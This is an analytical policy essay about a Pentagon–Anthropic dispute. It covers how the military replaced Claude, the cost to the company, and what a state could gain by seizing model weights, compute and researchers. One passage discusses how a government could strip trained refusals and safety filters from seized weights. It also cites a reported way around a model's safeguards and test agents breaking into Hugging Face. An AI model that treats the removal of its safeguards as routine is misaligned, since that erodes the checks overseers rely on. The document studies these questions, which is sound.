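A model needs permission to run on a classified network. On 1 May, nine weeks after OpenAI's agreement, Claude was still the only one with permission for classified operations, and the military was still using it, according to TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*. The Pentagon announced that day that the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products, which meant deployment was still to come, and officials were still testing in June.

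OpenAI started late partly by choice. It said it had earlier held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's vetting for Top Secret clearance took 18 months, and a replacement that took as long would not have arrived until August 2027, yet soldiers were using ChatGPT in Maven by September 2026. The comparison is rough, since the clearance covered a company rather than a model, but the Pentagon evidently moved much faster once it had a reason to.

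Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already ran secure data centres for the government, so the department could place new models inside them without building its own. Persistent demand makes substitution easier over time partly because the next supplier can use equipment the state has already paid for and approved.

Approval and integration overlapped, and no public schedule shows how long each took. Engineers can adapt software to a new model while security staff are still checking it, so adding their durations would overstate the total. The evidence is only enough to rank the causes of the delay. Rival models' general capability explains almost none of the 214 days, approval probably explains much of the spring, and integration explains much of the rest.

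### Claude in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. American forces kept using Claude, which the phase-out allowed. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that under Hegseth's order, Anthropic would continue to serve the department for the time being.

According to the BBC's sources, analysts used Maven to organise satellite pictures and drone video, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used it to write one-page briefs for their superiors. The sources called it a critical tool for sorting large amounts of information. A former senior official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when the order came.

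The Pentagon's use of Claude during the six months is poor evidence that nothing else would have worked, because a military at war will usually keep a familiar tool if it has permission to. Its use of Claude in September is better evidence, because by then officials had orders to stop and several other models to turn to. Even that use could be due as much to slow bureaucracy as to a lack of substitutes.

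The war also helped the government in court. The appeals judges excused the government's failure to hear Anthropic before the exclusion, partly because the war began within days. They were not persuaded that continued use of Claude Gov undermined the government's case, and they described the government's further work with Anthropic as limited. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) argues that this description seems contrary to the facts, and the BBC's reporting supports that view.

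### Mythos and the exception for cyber work

Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's. In May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with, citing the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

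This is the clearest sign of something the Pentagon could not easily replace. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a hostile party in March, so it had every reason to use another company's model for such sensitive work. It seems to have made an exception because Mythos could do something it badly wanted. News reports had also said that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, was using Mythos. OpenAI's March terms excluded that agency unless it signed a separate agreement, so OpenAI could not have replaced Mythos there under its first contract, however good its models were.

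If rival models improve at cyber work as fast as they have in general, a lead of a few points would disappear within months. But at any given time, the government would lose most if the developer of the most valuable cyber model withdrew, and next year that may be a different developer.

Officials outside the Pentagon were warmer towards Anthropic. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "We trust Anthropic", but Michael publicly reaffirmed the exclusion the next day, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Trump met Amodei twice at the White House at the end of the month and praised him afterwards.

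### What Michael said in November

On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker (2026), a website that republishes news and commentary, carries the exchange.

Michael's answer is narrower than the department's statement in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It does not rule out cyber defence with Mythos, office work or research, though he did not confirm any of these. He may also have been speaking loosely on live television.

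Michael said that Anthropic's terms of service forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, but Judge Lin had found that only two limits were in dispute by the end of the talks, and neither was that broad. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter terms for Anthropic's ordinary customers, who could include contractors that build weapons. If so, his complaint is partly valid for those contractors, but it misdescribes what Anthropic offered the Pentagon.

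Contractors are still working out what the exclusion requires of them. Those with the relevant clauses in their contracts may have to find where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and end it if the department tells them to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that whether these requirements cover general office functions will depend on the case.

### The scale of demand

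The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous systems and $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the command-and-control request.

The comparison exaggerates how small Anthropic's role was, because most of such a budget pays for drones, networks, sensors and staff, and very little goes to language models. Congress also has to approve the money. But the request shows that losing a supplier did not reduce the Pentagon's demand for AI. The Pentagon can easily afford overlapping products from several developers, as Michael wants, and can keep buying them when one developer leaves.

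Average use of GenAI.mil was modest. The Pentagon announced in May that more than 1.3 million of its people had used it in five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts, or about 15 to 70 per person. Most of these users could probably have changed models without noticing. Switching was harder for the much smaller number of analysts and programmers who had built Claude into their daily work.

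### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, points out that this is the company's own claim. No court has awarded it damages. Its original estimate of several billion dollars for 2026 assumed that all the government's measures would take effect, but Lin blocked the broadest of them in March, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

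Anthropic's other business has grown so quickly that the company could withstand even the full estimated loss. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A loss of $5 billion would be under 8 per cent of that, and the Pentagon agreement about 0.15 per cent. Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company will take in that year. The loss would therefore be a larger share of Anthropic's actual 2026 revenue, but still far too small to threaten its survival. Michael himself said in March that government work was a small part of the company's revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

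The refusal also brought in some customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart soon after the dispute became public, and some people switched to it from ChatGPT because of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. This publicity was free, although consumer subscriptions are worth much less than contracts with large companies.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul. Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating* reports that SpaceX had set the previous record when it went public in June. SpaceX's Grok had taken over some of Claude's work at the Pentagon, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

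Investors evidently did not think the exclusion would ruin the company, although nobody can know what they would have paid without it. The shares closed the first day at $97.17 and fell to within 50 cents of the offer price early the next morning. That same day, Michael repeated in a television interview that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about Michael's timing. New shares often fall after a first-day jump, so the interview may have had little to do with the drop.

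Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its clashes with the government could disrupt its wider business, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). The company has $900.9 billion of spending commitments over several years, which Amodei told CNBC "don't seem so large" beside its cash and revenue. They would be much larger relative to revenue if a new government measure drove away the civilian customers whose money let Anthropic afford the refusal.

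## What a government would gain by seizing weights, compute and research

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and bought from its rivals, so it never found out what the company's assets would be worth without the company. A government that seized an AI developer could copy the model weights in minutes, but they would lose much of their value within months. Often the compute would belong to someone else, and much of the research would be known only to staff, who could resign.

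| | Model weights | Compute | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | The developer's servers, rented data centres, sometimes customers' networks | Mostly cloud companies' data centres | Code, records and staff |
| Who owns it | The developer | Often a cloud company | The developer owns the code and records, but nobody owns the staff |
| How a state could take it | Copy the files | Take over the lease, or order the owner to supply capacity | Copy the records and try to keep the people |
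| What else the state needs | Chips, serving software, security | Power, engineers, a model to run | People who understand the records |
| How fast it loses value | Months | Years | Months for many results, longer for skills |

### Copying and running the weights

Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude, but an openly published model gives a rough idea. Kimi K3, the largest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Most of them take up 4 bits, or half a byte, each, for a total of about 1.4 terabytes. The full download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A portable drive could hold it, and a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 21 minutes.

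To run the model, an operator must load all the weights into the memory of fast chips. NVIDIA (2026) tested Kimi K3 on eight of its GB300 chips, each with roughly 288 gigabytes of memory. Together they hold about 2.3 terabytes, which fits the weights and leaves some room for users' requests. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, a trivial sum for a defence ministry.

Kimi K3 needs less computation than its size suggests. Its layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses only 16 for each fragment of text, so it calculates with 104 billion weights per fragment. The remaining weights must stay in memory because the next fragment may need different experts. One server could therefore serve an office, but the 1.3 million people who have used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform would need far more servers.

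Moonshot publishes instructions with Kimi K3, and free serving programs can run it, but an operator still has to know some odd details. For example, Moonshot trained the model to receive its own earlier reasoning at every turn of a conversation, which would be hard to work out from the weights alone. A government that seized a closed model would also need the developer's private serving software and probably some of the engineers who maintain it. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in favour of open models, concedes that running one in-house takes substantial expertise in updates, security and monitoring.

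The government would also have to protect the weights from theft, and it might already be too late. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. There is no public proof of a claim that broad, but if it is true, seizing the weights would not give the United States sole possession of them, because a stolen copy would work just as well in China.

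### Refusals in the weights and in the filters

The Pentagon already had a version of Claude on its networks, so seizing that version would only have freed the department from the contract. The government would have gained more from newer models and the ability to retrain them.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the software engineer John Allard imagines the Pentagon getting a new Claude model with no contractual limits on its use, and the model then refusing to help with automated killing or to sort intercepted emails. This could happen, but some of what users experience as refusal comes from separate filters around the model. Moonshot AI tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on 80 programming tasks, some of them about computer security. Anthropic's safeguards passed 13 of the tasks to a less capable model, while Fable 5 itself refused only one.

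A government that held the weights could leave the filters out, which would probably remove most of the obstruction on programming tasks like these at once. The test is weak evidence about requests to choose targets or watch citizens, which Anthropic may have trained Claude to refuse much more firmly. Hobbyists have often removed refusals from open models by retraining them, sometimes making the models worse, so a state with the weights and some competent engineers could probably overcome Claude's refusals in time.

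Filters can also hinder legitimate defence. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the company needed a model to analyse the attack. According to Nvidia's account in Daily Sabah, the filters on closed models could not distinguish attackers from defenders, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and examined more than 17,000 actions. Those who need a model without filters can sometimes download one, so a government would gain less by seizing a private one.

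### How long a lead lasts

Allard expects seized weights to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. In early 2026 he put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than two months after Fable 5 came out. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts K3 within three points of Fable 5 overall.

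The lead may still be longer than two months. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 against Fable 5's 70.0 on DeepSWE, a programming test, but 43.5 against 53.3 on a set of very hard academic questions. Developers also choose which tests to report, so this comparison may understate the gap. On the available figures, a lead over an open model lasts between a couple of months and most of a year, depending on the task.

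Time spent installing a seized model uses up a disproportionate share of the benefit. Suppose a government seizes a model that is five points ahead of the best alternative on Epoch AI's index, a lead of about four months at the recent rate of progress. If installation takes two months, only two months of the lead remain, and it has already shrunk to 2.5 points. If the benefit at any moment is proportional to the lead, the share left after a delay *t* is (1 − *t*/*T*)², where *T* is how long the lead lasts. Here that is (1 − 2/4)², or a quarter.

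The formula measures only the advantage over other models. Seized weights would keep their original abilities, and a model that sorts satellite pictures well enough stays useful even if a rival sorts them better. Allard accepts that armed forces often prefer a reliable older system, but he thinks small advantages matter most in fields such as cyberwarfare, where the Pentagon made its apparent exception for Mythos. Old weights also keep some commercial value. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the leading developers don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on an old one's answers.

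The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. A government that seized a new model would take nearly all of its earning power, while one that waited six months would get a less valuable model and a smaller advantage.

### Compute belongs largely to other companies

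Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, discloses how much of its compute the company rents. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once all the capacity is available, the SpaceX arrangements will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is nearly two-thirds of what the Pentagon has requested for AI-enabled command and control.

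If the government seized Anthropic, it would take over a lease on chips that Amazon and SpaceX own, along with a very large bill. Both companies already supply the Pentagon, so the government could rent from them directly instead of seizing Anthropic, or take only the small part of the capacity it needed. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht treats SpaceX's decision to rent out its compute as a sign that a company slightly behind the frontier may see little point in competing there. The decision also shows how easily compute can pass from one developer to another without the machines moving.

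Cloud companies also have some power over developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon alerted American officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards shortly before the government restricted the model, and suggests that control over a model's release may end up divided between the developer, the cloud company and the state. A cloud company could help a government take over a developer's servers, or delay the takeover by insisting on its own contracts.

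If the government placed a priority order for chips under the Defense Production Act, Nvidia would have to fill that order first and pass the priority on to its American suppliers. Such an order does not bind Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips. Anthropic's prospectus lists TSMC as one of the company's dependencies, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The order would mostly change who gets the existing chips, because TSMC's factories could not produce many more at short notice. A priority order for data-centre capacity would likewise take capacity from other customers.

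Allard estimates that new chips take months or years to arrive, but that a skilled new user could repurpose an existing cluster in weeks. Engineers would have to adapt their software to the chips and the network between them, and a classified user would also need security approval. Installing a finished model would be quicker than setting up a training run across tens of thousands of chips, where one faulty connection can hold up the rest. Even an experienced customer has to wait when the machines are not ready. Anthropic, for example, signed its SpaceX agreements between May and October 2026 and expected the last of the capacity in December.

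Chips lose value much more slowly than weights. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and an old chip can still run a new model if it has enough memory. Compute would be the most durable of the three assets for a government that expected to need AI for a decade, and it is also the easiest to buy.

### Research and the people who do it

A government could copy a developer's code, training data and records of past experiments. These would save a competent team a lot of work, especially the records of what failed. But a team with a different model design might struggle to use them, and rivals would soon discover some of the same methods on their own.

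Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully write down. Allard says that researchers often choose a training run's settings by instinct, and that experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands. He also says that Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, and still did not catch up. If he is right about the reason, having the people isn't enough unless they can work together. The loss of tacit knowledge is also part of why plutonium pits were hard to make again after Rocky Flats closed, even though the government had kept the designs.

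An order against a firm does not stop its employees from resigning. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour except as punishment for a crime. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there are generally free to change jobs. Congress could in principle draft researchers, as it has drafted soldiers and once considered drafting nurses, but it would need a new law that applies to individuals rather than firms. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a drafted researcher who failed had tried.

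The government has more power over foreign staff, because it controls their visas. Allard suggests that it could speed up renewals for companies it favours and slow them for others. That might move people between firms, but it might also send them abroad. Security rules can have the same effect by accident. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

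Pay would be a further problem if the state hired researchers directly. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) dismisses the idea that a public AI developer could rely on cheaper staff who believed in its mission, though Lockwood was writing about a civilian project. The nuclear laboratories have long avoided this problem by having contractors employ the scientists, outside the civil service pay scales, and a seized AI developer could do the same.

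### From access to direction to control

Allard's essay follows one developer as the government's demands grow. He says he is an engineer at OpenAI, where he works on the service through which other companies use its models, and that he used to work at Snorkel AI, a data company (Allard, on his personal website in late 2025). He therefore knows this kind of company from the inside, but as a software engineer at a competitor of Anthropic, he had no special knowledge of Anthropic or the Pentagon. He calls the story a thought experiment and says he invented the details.

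In the first stage, the government wants *access*. It forces the developer to supply an existing model on its terms, but the model soon becomes dated. The government then gets the latest version and finds that refusals have been trained into the weights. In the second stage, it wants *direction*, and orders the developer to retrain the model without the refusals. The developer complies, but staff work shorter hours and write more defensive memos, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Their teams need reorganising, which slows down work that has nothing to do with the military.

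*Control* comes in the third stage, after investors begin to worry that the government may take the company's property. The developer struggles to raise money for the compute it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts and in return demands board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff into groups that cannot talk freely to each other, and customers gradually leave. Eventually the state controls a firm that no longer makes the best models.

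The departures are the most believable part, since an OpenAI engineer resigned over a contract the company signed voluntarily. The financial collapse looks much less likely after the events of 2026. The government excluded Anthropic from defence work and later forced two of its best models offline, yet the company's share sale in November set a record. Allard describes the developers as far from profitable, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion mainly to the rising value of notes that convert into its shares. A company with that much money would not need a government rescue for some time. However, the government had only excluded and restricted Anthropic, and investors might have reacted very differently to a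 seizure.

Governments have also recruited scientists successfully in wartime. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, drew in many of the world's best physicists. Some had begun to keep secrets before the government asked them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that in 1940 Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

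These physicists cooperated because they feared a German bomb, and the government did not have to take over a company whose staff opposed the work. A state at war with an enemy that AI researchers feared might recruit them just as easily. But if a state seized a developer because its staff had refused to build surveillance tools, those staff would have good reason to leave. According to the Cairo Review, even China, which has much stronger powers over its companies, has preferred to steer its AI developers rather than seize them, because a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

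Allard raises a more serious objection to his own argument. AI systems now do part of the research, and every leading developer wants them to do more. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. Code is only one part of research, and people still chose most of the questions. But if research comes to depend on fifteen executives and many AI systems instead of two hundred researchers, mass resignations will matter less. A government could replace the executives and keep the AI systems running. The weights would then contain some of the skill that now leaves with the staff, and seizing them early would be more valuable than it is today.

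### When a developer closes

A developer that refuses a particular use, as Anthropic did, still has its weights, leases and staff. The state can wait for the developer's next model, keep negotiating or look for another supplier. Seizure would put a working organisation at risk to remove one restriction.

If the founders closed the company instead, Amazon and SpaceX would soon rent the chips to other customers, many of whom are short of compute. The researchers would soon join rivals, and the government could buy their later work from those firms, although a team that had worked well together might never do so again. The weights are the asset most likely to be lost, because someone with the right permissions can delete them in minutes. Another developer could train a similar model, but this would take months and a lot of compute.

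Losing the model would matter to the state for about as long as the model's lead would have lasted. The state would lose little if three rivals were a few weeks behind. But if no other model could find a certain kind of flaw in software, the state would lose that ability until someone else caught up. The best time to seize the weights would be before the company closed, but a public threat to do so would give the founders both a reason to delete them and the time to do it.

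A large company cannot dissolve itself so neatly. Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments and, since November, public shareholders. Mowshowitz says the founders have kept control through a special share class, but voting control would not release the company from its debts. Directors who destroyed the company's most valuable property could expect lawsuits. If the company went bankrupt, a trustee would normally try to sell the weights to repay creditors, perhaps to a rival or the government. Copies might also survive with cloud companies or on customers' secure networks. A small private laboratory with no debts could carry out the founders' plan much more easily.

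### Legal routes outside the Defense Production Act

The surest way to seize these assets is eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The government needs authority from Congress to use it, and the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation, usually market value. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, applied the clause to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for the public to "reclaim" AI, which he says companies built from other people's work without paying them. His complaint might support a tax or copyright claims, but the government would still have to pay for any property it took.

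Anthropic as a whole would cost about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. A copy of the weights would cost much less, but a court would find it hard to value, since the company would keep the original and lose only its exclusive use. There is no well-known case of the federal government taking software by eminent domain.

Under a related law, a copyright owner whose work a federal agency uses without permission can generally sue for money but cannot make the agency stop. In 2021 a federal appeals court held the government liable because the navy had copied 3D-graphics software from the German company Bitmanagement onto hundreds of thousands of computers without adequate licences. The company eventually won about $154,000, far less than it had asked for. This law could help an agency that already has a copy of a model and wants to exceed its licence, but it does not require anyone to hand over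 a copy. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program produces them.

Weights and training methods are valuable partly because they are secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. xAI has invoked this principle against a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. The Institute for Law & AI explains that xAI argues the law takes its secrets outright and also amounts to a taking by undermining their economic value. Lawfare reports that a federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and that the company appealed. A developer ordered to hand over its weights would have a much stronger claim.

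When Congress told TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the video app or lose access to the American market, TikTok argued that this was a taking of property without compensation. *TakeTok* examines that claim. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the next month against a free-speech challenge without deciding the takings question. Congress had forced a sale to a private buyer, so the case leaves open what the government would owe if it kept the software for itself.

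Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Developers rarely put their most valuable training methods in patent applications, so the act would not cover much of their research. Congress could go further and classify AI research, as it did with nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

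The main legal test involving software came in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing for his encryption program. A district court agreed that his code was speech, but the case produced no binding precedent. Even if courts upheld secrecy rules, they would stop a developer from sharing its research but would not give the government the means to use it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. It does not give the president a general power to take an American company's assets, and it exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

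The Commerce Department went further with AI. On 12 June 2026, it used export-control law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably distinguish them from other users, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department often sends companies private letters of this kind about sales of chip equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

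The order rested on a doubtful reading of the rules. They restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a person who asks Claude a question gets an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release. The department might reply that foreign rivals can train a copy by distillation if they collect enough answers. But its own rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs from this restriction, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The weights probably count as technology, so the government would have a stronger legal case for stopping Anthropic from sending them abroad.

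The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), a week after a lawsuit challenged it. The government obtained no weights, chips or staff in those 18 days, but it showed that it could stop a developer from earning money during a model's most valuable months, before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

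## 2024–2026: whether persistent demand makes seizure more or less likely

In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its best models for 18 days, but the government seized nothing. Military demand can make a future seizure more or less likely. The more a government wants a capability, the more it loses when a developer withholds it, and the more it might gain by seizing it. But strong demand also attracts other developers, and a government that can buy from them has less need to seize anything.

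### Predictions from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to surpass human abilities and decide the balance of military power, and he thought it absurd that the government would leave its development to a San Francisco start-up. He compared the project to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but he did not insist that the government take ownership of the developers. He thought they might join more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as aircraft makers do.

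Other writers that year expected the government to get what it wanted through lesser powers, an approach they called soft nationalization, and to nationalize developers only as a last resort. Officials might begin by requiring reports on new models, then place inspectors inside the companies, approve large training runs or choose who could buy the resulting models. They might eventually demand seats on the board. In 2008, for example, the government took control of the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies.

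These writers thought American policymakers saw private competition as the source of the country's lead over China. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses, so taking over only their AI laboratories would be very difficult legally and financially. Powers short of seizure would probably meet the government's security needs at a much lower cost.

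Events up to late 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, though his date has not yet arrived. The government used contracts, procurement law and export law, and did not take over any developer. But "soft nationalization" covers almost everything from a reporting rule to control of a board, so hardly any government action short of seizure could count against the forecast. Under the forecast, control would also grow step by step. In Anthropic's case, control grew and then partly receded, because a judge struck down the broadest measures and the Commerce Department withdrew its order.

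### Whether other suppliers remove the need for force

Before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about it in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* on Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that AI's strategic importance might make the dispute a matter of national security if there were no other AI companies. Because there were others, he thought the Pentagon should cancel the contract, pay any damages it owed and connect OpenAI's or Google's models to its classified networks, which he called a minor annoyance. The change took seven months, so he underestimated the difficulty, but he was right that the department could do it.

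Alexander thought an order under the Defense Production Act would be less bad than the supply-chain-risk designation. Forcing unwilling scientists to build a surveillance system would look authoritarian, bring bad publicity and make Congress question the act, and he considered those consequences a useful check on the government. He feared that the designation would let the government destroy a company without any legal review. That fear was overstated, since two courts reviewed the designation. He also doubted that the government should get weapons software from a company that hated its customer.

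Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was less reassured by the existence of other suppliers. He argued in *Anthropic and Alignment* that laws matter only when somebody can enforce them, so the outcome ultimately depends on who has power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. If AI is as important as nuclear weapons, he reasoned, a company that controls it and sets its own rules for the military is building a power base that could rival the state's, and no state would tolerate that. He concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position and left decisions about use to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

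Thompson conceded that current models were not nearly that powerful and said he did not want Anthropic destroyed. His argument is mainly a prediction about how states behave.

Thompson and Alexander disagree because they make different assumptions about what the government wants. Alexander assumes the Pentagon wants a tool, and it can buy a similar one from another company. Thompson assumes the government also wants to make sure nobody else holds such power independently. Buying from OpenAI would give the Pentagon its tool but leave Anthropic as independent as before.

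Thompson's prediction is hard to reconcile with another part of his article, where he writes that many organisations have strong incentives to build AI models and that openly published models make the world safer. If he is right, no single company is likely to have enough power to rival a state. He also recommends new laws and stronger oversight to deal with surveillance. Such laws could subordinate every developer to elected officials without destroying any of them. By late November 2026 Anthropic had kept its terms and its chief executive, and it was fighting the government in court, which a rival power would not usually do.

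### Public ownership

Some of the pressure for state ownership has little to do with military supply. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI* (2026). He argued that this would give the public a say in AI's future and a share of the wealth. At Anthropic's November offer price, half of the company would be worth about $750 billion.

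Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, calls in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) for expropriating an industry that he says is "embedding itself within the Security State". He would give its owners $20 and their bus fare, but the Takings Clause would require the government to pay them much more. Public ownership would not by itself weaken the industry's connection with the security agencies, because the same state would own the industry and run the agencies.

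President Trump also liked the idea of a public stake. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June, as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Officials had held preliminary talks with developers about handing over shares voluntarily, and the returns might have paid for a dividend to American households. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea with Trump in 2025, but Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

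In 2025, the US government converted $11.1 billion of public funding into a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. It had no comparable funding to convert at the leading AI developers, which raise most of their money privately. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for the proposed public stake.

David Sacks, who had recently resigned as Trump's adviser on AI, warned that Sanders's plan could speed up the merging of corporate and government interests. Thubron reports a related criticism that the government would both own shares in these companies and regulate them. It would also buy from them. If it owned part of OpenAI, it would profit when the Pentagon bought from OpenAI instead of a rival, which could make it harder for officials to keep several suppliers in business.

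Having several competing suppliers makes seizure less likely when the government wants a particular capability, but not when voters want a share of the industry. If five companies can make equally good models, someone who supports Sanders's tax as a way to spread AI's profits has a reason to tax all five.

### Forecasts with dates

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has warned AI companies that refusing to work with the military invites nationalization. *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the forecast he gave CNBC in June 2026 in two ways, as "full AI nationalization in two years" and as full nationalization becoming "the left's mainstream position within two years". The second claim is much weaker because a party can adopt a policy without winning an election or getting it through Congress. Karp also has a commercial interest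 in the warning. Palantir's military software runs other companies' models, so the company benefits when developers supply them without restrictions.

*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how a US president might use the Defense Production Act. Early in 2027, the president's advisers persuade him not to nationalize the leading AI developer, arguing that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In one of the scenario's two endings, he later uses the act to move computing power from the weaker American developers to the leader. The scenario illustrates one possible future and is not a forecast, but it suggests that a government might seize the assets of companies that have fallen behind and leave the most successful one in private hands.

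In late June 2026 traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance that American customers would have Fable 5 back by 1 July at about 30 per cent. The Commerce Department withdrew its order on 30 June. The 30 per cent estimate was not necessarily wrong, but most traders evidently expected the government to hold out longer.

### When seizing beats switching

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how the value of a capability and the supply of substitutes interact.

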